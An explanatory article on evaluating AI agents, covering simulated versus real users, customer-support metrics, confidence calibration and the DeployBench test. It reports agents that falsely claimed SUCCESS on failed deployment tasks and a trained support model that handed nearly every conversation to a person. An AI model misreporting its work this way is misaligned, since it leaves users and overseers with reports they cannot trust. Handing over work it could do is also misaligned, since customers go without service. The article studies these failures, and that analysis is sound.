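GPT-5 came last on the original airline tasks and first on the corrected ones. The gaps between models on the original tasks were small enough to be due to chance, so the faults mainly hid a large difference between the models, as flawed tests can in coding benchmarks. But the corrections may have made the tasks easier, because they gave the simulated customers more explicit instructions. Real customers sometimes say "the credit card" when they have two, and a good agent asks which one they mean.

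τ³-bench includes fixes from Amazon's audits and from other users, among them Anthropic, whose models are often tested on it. Scores from before and after March 2026 are therefore not directly comparable.

### Simulated and real customers

Yao and colleagues examined samples of failed airline conversations and blamed the simulated customer for at most 4% of them. Because they examined only failures, they could find cases where the simulation made an agent fail, but not cases where it made the agent's job too easy.

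In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in all 165 original tasks. An agent running on GPT-5.2 passed 63.6% of these conversations. The researchers then had 31 language models play the customer. The agent passed more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people, up to 77.8% of the time.

People shared less information, and the agent had to work harder to get it. About 29% of their messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The person playing the customer gave a name and postcode as "Daiki Johnson 80273", ran into an authentication error, and was later unsure which order to return. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, thanked the agent and finished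 in three. When instructed to act more like a person, GPT-5-mini became less polite but expressed uncertainty too often, and its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

The participants also said whether the agent had completed their task. They counted 70.6% of the failed conversations as successes, and 33% of the passes as unsuccessful or only partly successful. These figures and the pass rate imply that participants considered about 68% of conversations successful, close to the 64% that passed, but that their judgments differed from the grades in nearly half of the conversations.

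Many of these disagreements may come from errors in the answer key, since the study used the original tasks. In others, the participant may have been wrong, because a customer can't see the database and may not notice that a refund went to the wrong card. Some of the 33% may be correct refusals, which the survey recorded as a kind of "no". Participants' ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall performance were nearly the same for passes and failures, so the grade and the ratings can't replace each other.

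*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The study used three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, based on how often a GPT-4o agent had passed them with a simulated customer. The agent's average pass rate was 50% with the simulator and 45.2% with American participants, but the differences were larger at individual levels. With people, the agent passed 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with the simulator, and 39% of the time on tasks it had passed 60% of the time. Chance explains part of the gap on the tasks it had always failed, because an agent can fail five times in a row on a task it is able to pass.

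The agent's score also depended on which model simulated the customer. On the full set of retail tasks, it scored 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A single simulator can hide differences between groups of customers. The agent passed 50.6% of conversations with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 participants.

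In both studies, people talked to only one agent, so the results show that simulated customers can give the wrong success rate, but not whether they rank agents incorrectly. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to check the ranking.

### Chatbots and medical decisions

The same problem arises whenever a model depends on what a person tells it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial at the University of Oxford in which 1,298 people in the UK were given descriptions of patients with common conditions. Participants had to name relevant conditions and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used their usual methods, mostly internet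 searches. The researchers also gave the full descriptions to the models alone, and repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patients.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot chose the right action about as often as the control group and were less likely to name a relevant condition. In 16 of 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out necessary details. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73% of conversations, but people often didn't include it in their answers. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a brain haemorrhage, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

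Benchmark scores did not predict these failures. The models sometimes scored above 80% on medical exam questions about conditions for which people using the models scored below 20%. Simulated patients were not much better predictors. How often they chose the right action in each scenario was only weakly related to how often people did, and how often they named the right conditions was unrelated. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right action either every time or never, while people's answers varied much more.

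The trial took place in 2024, and newer models may be better at drawing out missing details. The participants also weren't ill, so they had less reason to describe every symptom carefully. But a test that gives the model a complete description can't measure how well the model gets that information from a user.

### Tests from support tickets and company workflows

*CirrusBench* (Yu, Hu et al., 2026) avoids simulated customers by reusing messages from real ones. Its 1,925 tasks come from cloud-computing support tickets that human staff had resolved. At each point where the support worker had to make a decision, the agent writes its own reply, and a model judge checks whether it contains the key information from the worker's reply. If that information is missing, the test continues only if the customer's next message still makes sense after the agent's reply.

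GPT-5, the best model on CirrusBench, solved 16.7% of the tasks that required tools and 23.8% of those that didn't. Models did worst when they should have asked the customer for more information, because they tended to propose a solution too early. A simulated customer who volunteers every detail would hide this weakness. CirrusBench also measures efficiency by counting the steps an agent skips and the text it generates. On tasks without tools, GPT-5 generated about 2,200 tokens per step, compared with about 250 for GPT-4o, which solved 7% of them.

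These success rates may be too low, because an agent that solves a problem differently from the support worker can fail the comparison. The customers were replying to that worker, so their later messages may not fit what the agent wrote. The benchmark also includes only problems that staff solved.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) instead made the grading stricter. Salesforce published the benchmark in December 2026, with 555 tasks in areas such as retail, payments and travel. Some tasks come from business applications that the company developed with practitioners, but all the records are synthetic. Depending on the task, the grade covers the agent's actions, their order, its replies, the final database and whether it did anything prohibited. The agent has to pass every check that applies.

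In one conversation, the agent charged a $15.50 purchase twice. Its reply and the order of its actions looked correct, but the customer's loyalty balance was 310 points instead of 155. A check of the final database catches this error, but it can miss an agent that tries a forbidden action and then reaches the right result. The additional checks are meant to detect such attempts. Across 16 systems, agents avoided everything forbidden in 91.2% of attempts at tasks with such restrictions, but only 66.8% of those attempts passed. Most of the failures came from not doing the permitted work properly.

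Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest average score, 85.5% over three runs, and passed 78.2% of the tasks all three times. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have passed only about 63% of them all three times, so many of its failures were on the same tasks. A company could hand those kinds of requests to human staff. But GPT-5-mini played the customers, and the results do not show which tasks would become unreliable with real customers.

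## Live customer support: resolution, handover and satisfaction

A company that uses an agent to serve real customers has no reference answer to check most conversations against. It has to use the transcript, its own records and what the customer does next to judge whether the problem is solved. The usual measures draw on different parts of this evidence.

| Measure | Usual meaning |
|---|---|
| Resolution rate | Share of conversations that the company counts as solved without a human agent |
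| Automation rate | Share that close without a human agent, whether or not the problem is solved |
| Handover rate | Share that the AI agent passes to a person, also called escalation |
| Repeat contact | Share of customers who get in touch again within a fixed time, such as 48 hours |
| CSAT | Customers' ratings after a conversation, usually from 1 to 5 |

Companies define these measures differently, and a small difference in wording can move a resolution rate by tens of percentage points.

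### When silence counts as success

Intercom charges businesses $0.99 for each resolution by its support agent, Fin, so it has had to publish a precise rule for what counts as one. Sher describes two kinds of resolution in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*. In a confirmed resolution, the customer replies to Fin's last answer with something like "That helped". In an assumed resolution, the customer leaves after the answer without asking for more help. A frustrated customer who leaves this way therefore counts as a resolution, and the business pays for it. If Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person, the business pays nothing.

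Intercom doesn't count a reply to a greeting as a resolution, nor a conversation that ends with an unanswered question from Fin. If the customer returns to the same conversation, Intercom deducts the resolution, even in a later billing period.

A conversation can still count as resolved after a member of staff steps in, if Fin has answered and the customer hasn't asked for more help. Intercom said the opposite at an event in May 2025, and corrected itself after bosbeest (2025) raised the matter on its user forum in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*. A conversation can count even when the customer has asked for a person, if the business has set Fin to collect details before the handover and the customer stops replying at that point.

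There is a reasonable case for counting a customer's silence as a resolution, since many people don't thank a chatbot and counting only confirmed resolutions would miss many solved problems. But Intercom's *Was that helpful?* (2025) acknowledges that confirmed resolutions are more valuable because they are a clearer signal. It also acknowledges that if Fin mistakes a bad experience for a good one, it may abandon the customer and charge the business unfairly.

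The count also depends on software that classifies customers' replies as positive, negative or neither. Intercom tested a smaller classifier as a possible replacement on 99,000 exchanges. It agreed with the old classifier on about 91% of the messages that the old one had labelled negative. Because the old classifier also makes mistakes, this figure doesn't show how accurate the new one is.

Other companies define resolution differently. SparrowDesk, another vendor, waits for 24 hours of silence before it counts a resolution. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the technology company T-Tech that counts a session as automated if the customer doesn't reply within a time limit. If the customer writes again later, that message starts a new session, and the earlier one still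 counts as automated. The system automated 45% of sessions by this definition. T-Tech's blind grading is better evidence of quality than this rate. Human operators graded the results without knowing which system had produced them, and they found no significant change in correctness.

To see how much silence can matter, suppose an agent handles 1,000 conversations. In 300 of them the customer confirms that the problem is solved, 400 end in silence, and the agent hands over the other 300. Under a rule like Intercom's, the resolution rate is 70%. If the confirmations are correct, the true rate is

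true resolution rate = 30% + 40% × s,

where s is the share of silent conversations in which the agent solved the problem. The true rate is 30% if it solved none of them and 70% if it solved them all. At $0.99 each, the business pays $693 for 700 resolutions, which comes to $2.31 per solved problem at the lower end.

Reading a sample of the silent conversations narrows the range. If a reviewer reads 100 of them, chosen at random, and judges that 60 were solved, the estimate is 54%, give or take about 4 points. The reviewer can still be wrong, because a transcript doesn't show whether the customer followed the instructions or whether the instructions worked.

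A company could raise its resolution rate without solving more problems, which is the causal form of Goodhart's law. If it hides the button for reaching a person, and 100 of the 300 customers who would have been handed over leave silently instead, they count as resolved and the rate rises from 70 to 80%.

### Audits of Fin's count

If a customer gives up on Fin and sends an email three days later, the email counts as a new conversation and Intercom makes no deduction. evidueMaker (2026) asked on Intercom's forum, in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, whether anyone had measured how often this happens. Nobody gave a rate. One user, whose company has about 2,000 conversations a month, had audited Fin's resolutions several times and typically found only a handful in which the customer was still struggling. In most of those, Fin had given a good answer that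 the customer didn't follow or didn't like.

Another user suggested matching customers by email address or phone number across all channels, then looking for new contacts within 72 hours and within seven days. Someone also has to read a sample of the matches, since a customer may have returned with a new problem. A third user pointed out that if Fin says a refund is on its way but the refund fails, the customer may leave happy. To catch this harder case, the company has to check its payment records, much as τ-bench compares the final database with the correct one.

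These are informal reports, and evidueMaker was thinking of building a product to audit such counts. CraftedStays' *When Your AI Support Tool Isn't Actually Supporting Your Customers*, by the founder of a company that makes booking websites, reports a far worse result. Over 60 days, Fin's dashboard showed a resolution rate of 84.5%. The founder had Claude read the company's conversations from the same period, and by Claude's count Fin had handled only 11.5% correctly without a person.

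The dashboard's and the audit's percentages differ by 73 points, but they have different denominators. The dashboard's figure is 87 of the 103 conversations in which Fin took part (84%). The audit's is about 31 of all 270 conversations (11%), including many that Fin never joined. If all 31 were among the 103, the audit's rate for those conversations would be about 30%. Another problem is that the audit found 177 conversations in which a person had to correct Fin, more than the 103 in which Fin took part according to the dashboard. The post also mentions no human check of Claude's verdicts. Fin may well have performed badly at this company, but the audit isn't reliable enough to establish how badly.

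### Human agents with AI assistance

Support departments counted resolutions and surveyed customers long before AI could handle a conversation alone. *Generative AI at Work* by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025), the best-known early study of AI in customer support, used both measures to evaluate human agents. It covered 5,172 agents at a software company, some of whom received an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. The company introduced the assistant gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those who didn't have it yet.

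With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced agents gained the most, while the most experienced gained a little speed and lost a little quality. Customer satisfaction barely changed, as measured by the net promoter score, which is based on how likely customers are to recommend the company. Measuring only resolution rate or only satisfaction would therefore have given an incomplete account of the assistant's effects.

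In that study a person still approved every reply, while the newer studies test agents that answer customers directly. All the newer studies were written by employees of the companies involved. Companies have little reason to publish a failed launch, so the reported gains may be larger than a typical buyer would see. Conflicting results within one test are more informative, because nobody at the company had a reason to want them.

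### More automation and slightly lower ratings

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-day A/B test of a new support agent at T-Tech. The agent answers questions about a referral programme, such as why a bonus hasn't arrived. It can look up a customer's records but not change them. T-Tech randomly assigned customers to this agent or to its existing scripted bot. The test covered 17,745 conversations with the agent and 17,552 with the bot.

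| Outcome | Scripted bot | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without a human operator | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Operators' time per customer | 134 seconds | 93 seconds |
| Customer asked for an operator | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| Repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Repeat contact within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |
| Reviewed interactions with an error | 25.9% | 9.3% |
| Average CSAT | 4.45 | 4.38 |
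| Negative ratings | 18.8% | 20.4% |
| Response rate for ratings | 10.1% | 8.8% |

Automation rose by 17.5 points (confidence interval 16.4 to 18.8). Stoianov and colleagues also tracked repeat contact, because a closed conversation doesn't necessarily mean the problem was solved. Fewer customers came back, which suggests that the new agent wasn't merely making customers give up. Customers asked for an operator about as often as before, so most of the fall in handovers probably came from cases that the old bot used to hand over without being asked.

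The two rates also give a range for a stricter measure, the share of conversations that closed without an operator and without another contact within 48 hours. If both rates cover the same conversations, this share was between 51.9% and 71.1% for the new agent and between 29.2% and 63.3% for the bot. The ranges overlap, so an improvement is likely but not certain from the published totals.

The error rates come from trained assessors who didn't know which system had handled each conversation. An error counted only if at least three of five assessors chose the same category. Most of the improvement came from a drop in actions unrelated to the customer's needs, from 17.1% to 1.5% of the 747 interactions reviewed. Irrelevant advice rose from 4.4% to 6.6%, but this could be due to chance.

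CSAT, however, fell by 0.075 points. Stoianov and colleagues report that the fall wasn't statistically significant, which is consistent with a rough calculation. If the response rates apply to all conversations, there were about 1,770 ratings of the bot and 1,560 of the agent. Individual ratings with these averages probably vary by a little over one point, so the plausible range for the change in CSAT runs from a fall of about 0.15 to no change. The plausible range for the share of negative ratings runs from a fall of about 1 percentage point to a rise of 4. The test therefore doesn't show that customers were less satisfied, but a modest drop remains possible.

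The response rate fell by more than chance would explain, so the people who rated the new agent may differ from those who rated the bot. Random assignment doesn't correct for that. Fewer customers also talked to a person, and some may have missed that contact even though the new agent made fewer mistakes.

After the launch, average CSAT stayed at about 4.1 for four weeks, lower than in either group during the test, while automation rose to between 84 and 88%. Without a control group, T-Tech can't tell whether the agent caused the lower scores or customers were bringing different problems. A company that cares about satisfaction has good reason to keep a small share of customers on the old system for longer than eight days.

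### Fewer offers of a person, about as many handovers

A support assistant can also mention handovers more or less often without changing how often they happen. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a redesign of Airbnb's support assistant. In the old version, one model both chose what to do and wrote the reply, so it could write "an agent can help" without having decided to involve one. In the new version, a large model decides what to do, including whether to hand over, and a smaller model writes the reply and can't change those decisions.

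Airbnb tested the new version on a small share of users, with 1,328 in the control group and 1,346 in the treatment group. Replies that offered to connect the user to a person fell from 9.56% to 2.49%, and those that transferred the user after a request fell from 5.60% to 3.08%. But the rate of actual handovers fell only from 8.56% to 8.20%.

Counting only the offers would show a 74% reduction in escalation, although the human staff would have had nearly as much work as before. Zhao and colleagues find the steady handover rate reassuring because it suggests that the assistant wasn't keeping people from the help they needed. That is a fair reading, but the test was too small to show that handovers hadn't changed. If the rate is a share of users, the results are consistent with a true fall of two percentage points.

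In a larger test, with about 139,000 sessions in each group, Airbnb's combined measure of escalation did fall slightly, by about 1.7 points. Self-solve, roughly the share of sessions that users settle without a person, rose by about 1.8 points. The small test's estimate of the gain in self-solve had been nearly three times as high, at 5.1 points, with an interval from −2 to +12. Such an overestimate can easily happen when a company reads a result before it has enough data.

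### Do offline scores predict live results?

The strongest claim that offline scores predict live results comes from Nubank, a financial company with more than 100 million users. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) followed successive versions of an agent that answers questions about card deliveries. Model judges checked its conversations for faults such as failing to look up the delivery or leaving the problem half solved. The offline score was the average failure rate on these checks.

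In live support, Nubank measured the self-service rate, which is the share of requests resolved without a person, and the transactional net promoter score (tNPS), which is based on a customer survey right after a support conversation. The two best versions cut the offline failure rate by about 20 to 25 points compared with the original, and tNPS rose by 37 points. tNPS hardly changed for another version that had barely improved offline. The self-service rate rose by as much as 29 points. Gupta and colleagues conclude that their offline evaluation "reliably predicts production impact".

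About ten versions of one agent are too few to support such a general claim, though the pattern is encouraging. Gupta and colleagues call the correlation strong but don't give a coefficient. Even a correlation of 0.8 across ten independent versions would be compatible with a true value from about 0.34 to 0.95.

The versions weren't independent, either. The original could only search help articles and transfer customers to a person. Later versions gained access to delivery records and a step-by-step procedure, and could reissue a card. Changes this large should improve almost any sensible measure, so the correlation shows that the offline score detects big improvements. It doesn't show whether the score also detects small ones, which a team choosing between two nearly finished versions needs to know.

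Nubank also used the offline scores to screen out unpromising versions before they reached many customers. This is sensible, but it limits what the company can learn about the scores, because it may never have found out if a low-scoring version would have pleased customers.

Results for the other agents in the study suggest that the relationship between offline failures and tNPS varies by job. For an agent that helps customers with overdue debt, offline failures fell by only 3.5 points while tNPS rose by 40. For one that answers questions about credit limits, failures fell by about 15 points on one check and 11 on another, but tNPS rose by only 4.5. The live gain depends on how bad the previous system was and on what customers care about, and the offline checks may measure neither.

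Results from Keeta, a food-delivery service owned by Meituan, are less clear-cut. In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained six successive versions of a support model to replace GPT-5.4. Each version's offline score is the average of its pass rate on simulated cases and the share of conversations in which inspection finds no serious fault. Each version then served some customers while GPT-5.4 served the rest. Satisfaction is the share of ratings with four or five stars.

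| Version | Offline score | Satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| V0 | 93.29 | −4.57 |
| V1 | 94.39 | −8.02 |
| V2 | 94.93 | −4.87 |
| V3 | 95.42 | −3.13 |
| V4 | 95.53 | +0.34 |
| V5 | 96.07 | +1.73 |

The offline score rose with every version, but the satisfaction gap widened before it closed. The rank correlation is 0.83, but six versions in random order would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 6% of the time. Few customers leave ratings, so the early dip may also be chance, and the true difference behind the final 1.73-point lead over GPT-5.4 could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 points worse to 6 points better.

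Keeta's experiments also show why an offline score needs to combine more than one measure. One training method produced a model that handed nearly every conversation to a person in its first reply. Inspection found serious faults in 1.88% of its conversations, the lowest rate among the models Keeta compared, because it did almost nothing that could go wrong. But it passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases.

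T-Tech found that an offline score ranked the wrong agent higher. Before its main A/B test, it tried several agents on live customers for nine days. It had trained one of them partly to match the way human operators answer. A model judge, which T-Tech had checked against human labels, preferred this agent to the one T-Tech eventually chose in 74.2% of offline comparisons, excluding ties.

| Agent | Matched the customer's need offline | Offline answers with unsupported or rule-breaking claims | Closed without an operator, live | Critical errors, live |
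|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to copy a stronger model | 80.4% | 13.6% | 82.2% | 3.1% |
| Trained to match operators' style | 72.4% | 23.5% | 78.6% | 2.8% |
| Chosen agent | 71.5% | 8.6% | 84.4% | 0.9% |

The chosen agent ranked first on both live measures, although it ranked last offline at matching the customer's need. The rate of unsupported or rule-breaking claims ranked the three agents in the same order as live automation. This match is weak evidence for trusting that score, because GPT-5.5 had a higher rate of such claims (17.5%) than the chosen agent and still closed slightly more conversations (85.2%). With so few agents, some offline score will usually match the live ranking by luck. A company can only find out which score continues to match by recording its prediction before the next test.

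### What customer ratings add

A weakness of CSAT is that most customers don't answer the survey. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) used transcripts to predict satisfaction for every support session. The average predicted score was 3.62 for the 537 sessions in which customers answered the survey and 2.91 for the 8,343 others. The average across all sessions was 2.95, so the survey group alone would overstate satisfaction by about two-thirds of a point. The predictions can be checked only against actual ratings, so they may be less accurate for customers who didn't leave one. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (2026), which covers 70,000 support conversations, also found that customers who leave ratings are somewhat more positive, but it describes the differences as modest.

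Ratings also reflect things the agent doesn't control. Jiang and colleagues decided against training their model on satisfaction, partly because ratings depend on late couriers, refund policy and the food itself. A customer may also give an agent one star for correctly refusing a refund, or five stars for promising a refund that it never issues.

A company can raise its agent's ratings by choosing which conversations the agent keeps. Suppose an agent has a tNPS of 60 on the easy 80% of requests and −20 on the hard 20%, for an average of 44. If it hands all the hard requests to people, its tNPS rises to 60 without any improvement in the agent, and its self-service rate falls by 20 points. Gupta and colleagues point out this trade-off, which is a good reason to report the two measures together.

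Still, tone is part of the service. A customer who has to repeat an order number three times, or who gets a cheerful reply to an angry message, has been served badly even if the refund arrives. Resolution and automation rates don't measure this, but T-Tech's assessors count a failure to respond to a customer's frustration as an error. A customer asking for a refund or a password reset mostly wants the result, while one complaining about a ruined holiday may also care a good deal about being heard.

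Ratings can also expose false resolutions, because a customer who left without replying may still answer a survey. Sher, in *Fin AI Agent reporting*, notes that Intercom has replaced the CSAT charts in its standard report on Fin with its own Customer Experience score, although businesses can add the charts back. A business that pays for assumed resolutions has a reason to restore the charts and to look at the ratings of those conversations separately.

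In the example with 1,000 conversations, suppose the company asks the 400 silent customers whether their problem is solved. Forty reply, and 14 of them say no. Those 14 are false resolutions that were included in the 70% figure. If the other 360 customers resemble the 40 who replied, there are about 140 false resolutions in total, and the true resolution rate is about 56%. If people who ignore surveys are less satisfied, as the transcript study suggests, the true rate is probably lower than that. Without any assumption about the 360 who did not reply, the true rate could be anywhere from 32.6% to 68.6%, which is only slightly narrower than the 30–70% range before the survey.

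## Stated confidence and actual success

A company could prevent many false resolutions if its support agent handed over the conversations it was likely to get wrong. That takes a good estimate of the agent's chance of success in each case. The estimates should be calibrated, so that about 80% of the cases rated at 80% succeed. They should also discriminate, meaning they are higher for cases that will succeed than for cases that will fail. A model can do well on either and badly on the other.

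### Calibration error, the Brier score and discrimination

Suppose a coding agent writes ten patches. It states 90% confidence in five of them, and three of those work. It states 60% confidence in the other five, and two of those work.

Expected calibration error (ECE) puts predictions with similar confidence into groups and averages the gap between confidence and success, giving larger groups more weight:

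ECE = sum over groups of (share of predictions) × |success rate − average confidence|.

Here it is 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.25, so the agent's confidence is off by 25 percentage points on average. The result can depend on the grouping, because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same group cancel out.

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

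Brier score = average of (p − y)².

A patch rated at 90% adds 0.01 if it works and 0.81 if it fails. One rated at 60% adds 0.16 if it works and 0.36 if it fails. The score is (3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.305, and lower is better.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The ten patches form 25 pairs of one success and one failure. The successful patch has higher confidence in 9 pairs and equal confidence in 12, so AUROC is (9 + 6) / 25 = 0.60.

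| Stated confidence in ten patches, five of which work | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for five (three work), 60% for five (two work) | 0.25 | 0.305 | 0.60 |
| The same, with every figure lowered by 25 points | 0.05 | 0.243 | 0.60 |
| 50% for all ten | 0 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| 90% for the five that work, 10% for the five that fail | 0.10 | 0.010 | 1.00 |

The agent that always states 50% is perfectly calibrated, but it gives a programmer no reason to check one patch before another. The agent in the last row is less well calibrated but far more useful, because a programmer can use its stated confidence to identify every bad patch.

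Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, consider AUROC less useful than calibration for deployment because it doesn't show whether stated confidence matches the actual success rate. That is true, but a company with records of past work can correct confidence scores that are consistently too high, as in the second row of the table. Correcting the scores can't separate good patches from bad ones that received the same confidence.

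### Where the confidence figure comes from

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability it gives to the letter "B" can serve as its confidence in that answer. For a longer answer, researchers can multiply the probabilities of all its tokens, but this gives the probability of that exact wording rather than the probability that the answer is correct. A correct code patch could be written in thousands of ways, each very improbable.

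Another method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works for almost any task, although the reply depends on how the request is phrased. Researchers can also ask the same question many times and use the share of answers that agree as the confidence. If eight of ten answers mean the same thing, the confidence in that answer is 80%. This takes more computing, and the confidence can be high for a wrong answer if the model repeats the same mistake.

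Users usually don't see these figures and must rely on the wording of an answer, which is a poor guide to whether it is correct. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75% of models' wrong answers expressed no doubt. Answers that expressed doubt were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for those that didn't, and expressed doubt predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.56.

### Effects of training on preferences

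Language models first learn to predict the next token in text, which tends to produce well-calibrated token probabilities. If an answer is right 70% of the time in a certain kind of case, the model minimizes its average penalty by giving that answer a probability of 70%. In later training on human preferences, the model instead gets the highest average reward by always choosing the answer raters usually prefer. If that is the answer that is right 70% of the time, its probability can approach 100% without it being right any more often.

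The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023), which shows that the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning and matched it less well afterwards. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the charts.

Later research has partly supported this finding. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of one small model and measured each version's confidence in the meanings of its answers. The version trained on preferences was significantly miscalibrated, while the original and the version trained only on example answers were better calibrated. This suggests that preference training caused the miscalibration, rather than further training in general. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) found that preference-trained models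 tend to put nearly all the probability on one option, whether or not it is correct, and that further training on knowledge of the subject reduced the problem.

Post-training does not always harm calibration. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that post-trained Qwen3 models had lower calibration error and higher AUROC than their base versions across model sizes. Their post-training had several stages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training. The chat format may also affect confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite research in which models were significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's.

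Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at developers' public reports for nine model families, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Benchmarks may also encourage overconfidence. Kalai and colleagues point out that if a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn none, a model should always guess, since even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, only WildBench gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. On SWE-bench, for example, an agent that reports it can't fix a bug scores no better than one that submits a bad patch.

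Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with a chance p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 60% sure expects to lose 0.6 points by answering, and one that is 90% sure expects to gain 0.6.

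Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested how scoring affects whether a simple safeguard looks worthwhile. A model answered each of 4,326 factual questions twice and declined to answer if its two replies were inconsistent. For GPT-5, the safeguard cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, but it also cut correct answers from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With a point deducted for each wrong answer, the score would have risen from 0.05 to 0.28.

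The researchers also told the models the penalty for a wrong answer. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard. They would have done better by declining every question, which is strong evidence of overconfidence.

The argument shows that benchmarks create an incentive to guess, but not how much of models' overconfidence comes from that incentive. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely say how sure a model should be before it answers.

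### From exam questions to long tasks

Language models can be well calibrated on exams. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4 was correct 93% of the time on answers to which it gave an average probability of 96%. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, was correct only 55% of the time on answers with a similar probability.

Such results may not carry over to long tasks. On a multiple-choice question, the model only has to compare a few possible answers. An agent that repairs software may take dozens of steps, and small errors in confidence can build up. Suppose a task has 50 steps that must all succeed, and the agent's confidence in each is 99% when the true rate is 97%. If the steps are independent, the implied chance of finishing the task is 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, but the true chance is 0.97⁵⁰, or 22%, so an error of 2 percentage points per step becomes an error of 39 points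 for the whole task. Agents can correct some of their mistakes, so the effect may be smaller in practice.

The agent also has to work out what counts as success. A multiple-choice exam question has one correct answer, but a request to fix a login page may leave out much of what the company needs. So the agent may correctly believe that its patch passes its own tests but wrongly believe that the job is done.

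### DeployBench: agents that stop too early

This last problem was common in *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether agents can get published research software running. Each of its 51 tasks provides a paper, its code and a newly installed Linux machine. The agent must install whatever the software needs, then write a report giving the status as SUCCESS, PARTIAL or FAILED. A hidden program then runs a short version of one of the paper's experiments and checks the output.

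Five models attempted every task using the same harness. The best, GPT-5.3-Codex, passed 51.0% of the tasks, and the worst, GPT-5.4-Mini, passed 7.8%. In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent ended the run itself with time and steps remaining. In the other 79, it ran out of time or steps.

| Model | Runs the agent ended | Passed | Failed, reported SUCCESS | Failed, other report or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
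| GPT-5.3-Codex | 31 | 19 | 12 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 28 | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Grok-4.20 | 32 | 4 | 11 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 45 | 3 | 17 | 25 |
| Total | 161 | 59 | 60 | 42 |

One of the 59 passing runs reported PARTIAL, so at most 58 of the 118 SUCCESS reports were correct, or about half. By contrast, 32 of the 33 runs that reported PARTIAL failed. A user could therefore trust a report of trouble much more than a report of success. But the three strongest models never reported trouble when they ended a failed run. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the fewest false claims, partly because most of its failed runs ended when it ran out of time or steps.

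These three models had tested their work in all of those failed runs, but the tests were too weak or checked the wrong thing. In one task, the paper introduced AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models. GPT-5.3-Codex installed the paper's code library, tried it on a toy model and reported SUCCESS. The hidden program then tried to train the language model from the paper and stopped immediately because a library needed for the experiment was missing.

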